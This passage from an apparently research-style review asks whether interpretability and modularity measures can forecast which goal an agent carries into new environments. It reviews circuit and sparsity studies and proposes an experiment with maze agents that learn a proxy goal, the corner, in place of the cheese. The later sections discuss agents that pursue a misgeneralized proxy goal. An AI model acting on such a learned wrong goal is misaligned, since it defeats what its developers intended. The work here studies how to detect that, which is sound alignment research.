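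In the third, two larger models judged whether statements about sports were plausible. Asking them to reason step by step improved their accuracy and made their circuits more stable. This task had no obvious subtasks, so Sun divided the questions at random into five groups. Sun acknowledges that the comparison therefore measures how much the circuits vary between random samples, not whether a model uses the same method for different kinds of problem.

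Sun measured circuits and accuracy on the same subtasks, so these results link the two but do not forecast performance on data the researcher has not examined. Poor performance could also lower the correlation by making the importance of each connection harder to estimate. Stability is closer to reuse than to modularity, because a model that used one tangled circuit for everything would have perfectly stable circuits but no modules.

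*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) comes closer to a forecast. It introduces a score that ranks networks by their expected performance in a new domain, using only circuits from the original one. The paper also proves that similarity measures based only on the geometry of activations cannot distinguish networks with robust circuits from networks without them. Like Sun's measure, the score is about how well a network will perform, so a low rank would not identify which wrong goal an agent had learned.

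### Removing features that should not matter

Inspecting a network can also reveal which cue it relies on before a shift makes that cue misleading. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used two language models to build classifiers that tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

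The researchers first used sparse autoencoders to divide each model's activity into features that people can interpret. To find the features that mattered most to the classifier, they estimated

effect of a feature = loss with the feature set to zero − original loss.

The resulting circuits contained 67 features in the smaller model, Pythia, and 46 in the larger one, Gemma. The team examined each feature and judged 55 of Pythia's and 43 of Gemma's irrelevant to profession. One of these promoted words associated with women. The team removed the irrelevant features and then retrained only the final layer on the original biased data.

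| Classifier | Pythia, all groups | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, all groups | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Irrelevant features removed, final layer retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

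The figures are accuracies for predicting profession on the balanced test data. The worst group is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession that the classifier classified least accurately. After retraining, the edited classifiers did almost as well as classifiers trained on balanced data, even though gender still matched profession perfectly in their own training data.

This is the closest parallel to correcting a proxy goal without finding new training levels where the proxy fails. The features showed which cue the classifier used, and people decided it was the wrong one. But Marks and colleagues had chosen the data, so they already knew gender was the misleading cue when they judged the features. Recognizing an unexpected proxy in an agent could be much harder.

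The same experiment failed with neurons. Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose the neurons that contributed most to the classifier's reliance on gender, 55 in Pythia and 43 in Gemma. Removing them raised the worst-group accuracy only to 41.5% in Pythia and lowered it to 5.6% in Gemma, because the same neurons also helped identify professions. Gender and profession were therefore fairly separate in the network's features but entangled in its neurons, so any modularity score would depend on which units the researchers used.

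### Sparser activity on harder inputs

"Sparse" has yet another meaning in Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, who studied how widely a language model spreads its activity in its last layer. For the activity h at the end of a prompt, they calculated

Σ (hᵢ² over the largest k% of values) / Σ (hᵢ² over all values).

If a layer had only four values, (3, 1, 1, 1), the largest quarter would account for 9/12, or 75%, of the sum of squares, compared with 25% for (2, 2, 2, 2). A higher share means sparser activity.

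Activity became sparser when mathematics problems were harder, multiple-choice questions had more wrong options, prompts were longer, or a prompt contradicted what the model had learned. The trend was clear in averages over many questions but noisy for single ones. In a model the team trained from scratch, activity first became more concentrated, then spread out again on familiar material. The team suggests that activity remains sparser on unfamiliar inputs because the model has learned them less thoroughly.

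The September 2026 version of the paper mainly concerns task difficulty, despite its title, and only some of its tests involve distribution shift in the usual sense. The result also doesn't bear directly on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, because having few active values in a layer doesn't imply that few causal mechanisms have changed in the world or that few parts of the network need retraining. Sparse activity may be a sign that a question is hard, but it doesn't indicate which rule or goal the model will follow.

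### Modularity scores and goals

None of these studies measured modularity or forecast an agent's goal.

| Study | What it predicts or reveals | Internal feature |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Which rule a network follows | Attention on training-type inputs |
| Huang and colleagues | Whether an answer is correct | A known intermediate step, checked on the new input |
| Sun | Differences in accuracy between subtasks | Similarity of circuits |
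| Marks and colleagues | Which cue a classifier uses | Interpretable features |
| Jin and colleagues | How hard an input is | Concentration of activity |

No study appears to have scored many networks for modularity and tested whether the score predicts which goals carry over to new environments. The closest studies measure other outcomes. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017) describes 300 repeated training runs on data made of independent parts. With some training settings, the more modular networks had lower error on new data, but those data came from the same distribution as the training data.

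Even the direction of such a relationship may vary. *Emergence and reconfiguration of modular structure for synaptic neural networks* (2023) examines networks that learn to recognize inputs they have seen before. The correlation between modularity and accuracy rose early in training and then declined. The correlation between accuracy and flexibility, a related measure of how readily neurons change modules, went from positive to negative.

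*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) cites experiments in which more modular networks did better on new combinations in questions about images, but also evidence that networks often fail to make the best use of their modules. Chang and colleagues compared a few modular and non-modular designs for relearning decisions, and Qian and colleagues did the same for mathematical functions. Such comparisons show whether a design helps on average, but not whether someone could inspect a particular network and forecast its goal.

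### A decisive experiment

A direct test would need several hundred agents that do equally well in training but pursue different goals when the intended goal and its proxy no longer coincide. Mazes with cheese near a corner would work if training produced some agents that seek the cheese and others that seek the corner. Brown and Young showed with their 298 agents that this scale is practical, and they published their code and data.

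The number of agents matters more than the number of test mazes for detecting a correlation between modularity and the survival of the goal. Under the usual statistical assumptions, about 190 agents would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and about 780 would be needed for a correlation of 0.1. More mazes would measure each agent's preferences more precisely but would not make up for having too few agents.

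Many of the agents should differ only in their random seeds. Otherwise, a training setting that affects both modularity and goals could create a misleading correlation between them. Depth and weight decay, for instance, largely determined which rule the parenthesis networks followed. One option is to train 50 agents in each of ten settings and compare agents within each setting.

The experimenters would take two measurements from every agent, using only training levels. The first, m, is how separate the machinery for choosing a target is from the machinery for moving. They should measure m in more than one way, for example by clustering the connections and by ablating each cluster, because these methods can disagree. The second, x, is what the target-choosing machinery responds to. It could range from −1, if the agent's target depends entirely on the corner, to 1, if it depends entirely on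 the cheese. They could estimate x from how sensitive the chosen target is to small changes in the pixels that show the corner and those that show the cheese.

They would then test the frozen agents in mazes where the cheese and the corner lie in different directions, and record skill and goal separately. If y is the share of mazes in which an agent heads for the cheese, a simple model is

y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂m + b₃xm.

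Modularity alone should have little effect (b₂ close to zero), because a modular agent can seek either target. The structural hypothesis predicts that b₃ is positive, meaning that the measured target predicts behavior better in more modular agents. If b₀ = 0.5, b₁ = 0.1, b₂ = 0 and b₃ = 0.3, changing x from −1 to 1 raises the forecast from 40% to 60% in an agent with no modularity (m = 0) and from 10% to 90% in a fully modular agent (m = 1).

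A second prediction is that failures of goal and failures of skill should occur together more often in less modular agents.

The experimenters should record their forecasts before running the tests and include settings they did not use to develop the method. They should also compare these forecasts with others based on training settings and on training history, where the strongest rival is latent policy gradients. If the experiment used language models, another rival would be the formula that predicts alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning. Modularity would be useful only if forecasts based on it were more accurate than these alternatives.

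The experimenters could then train copies of the agents further with the cheese in random places, and check whether the more modular agents change mainly in the parts that choose a target.

The experimenters could test whether modularity causes any of these differences by randomly choosing which agents to train with a penalty that encourages modules. The penalty might affect goals in some other way, so they would need to repeat the comparison with a different method of producing modules. They could also overwrite each agent's chosen target with the cheese's true position, as in the imagined test of the CoinRun selector.
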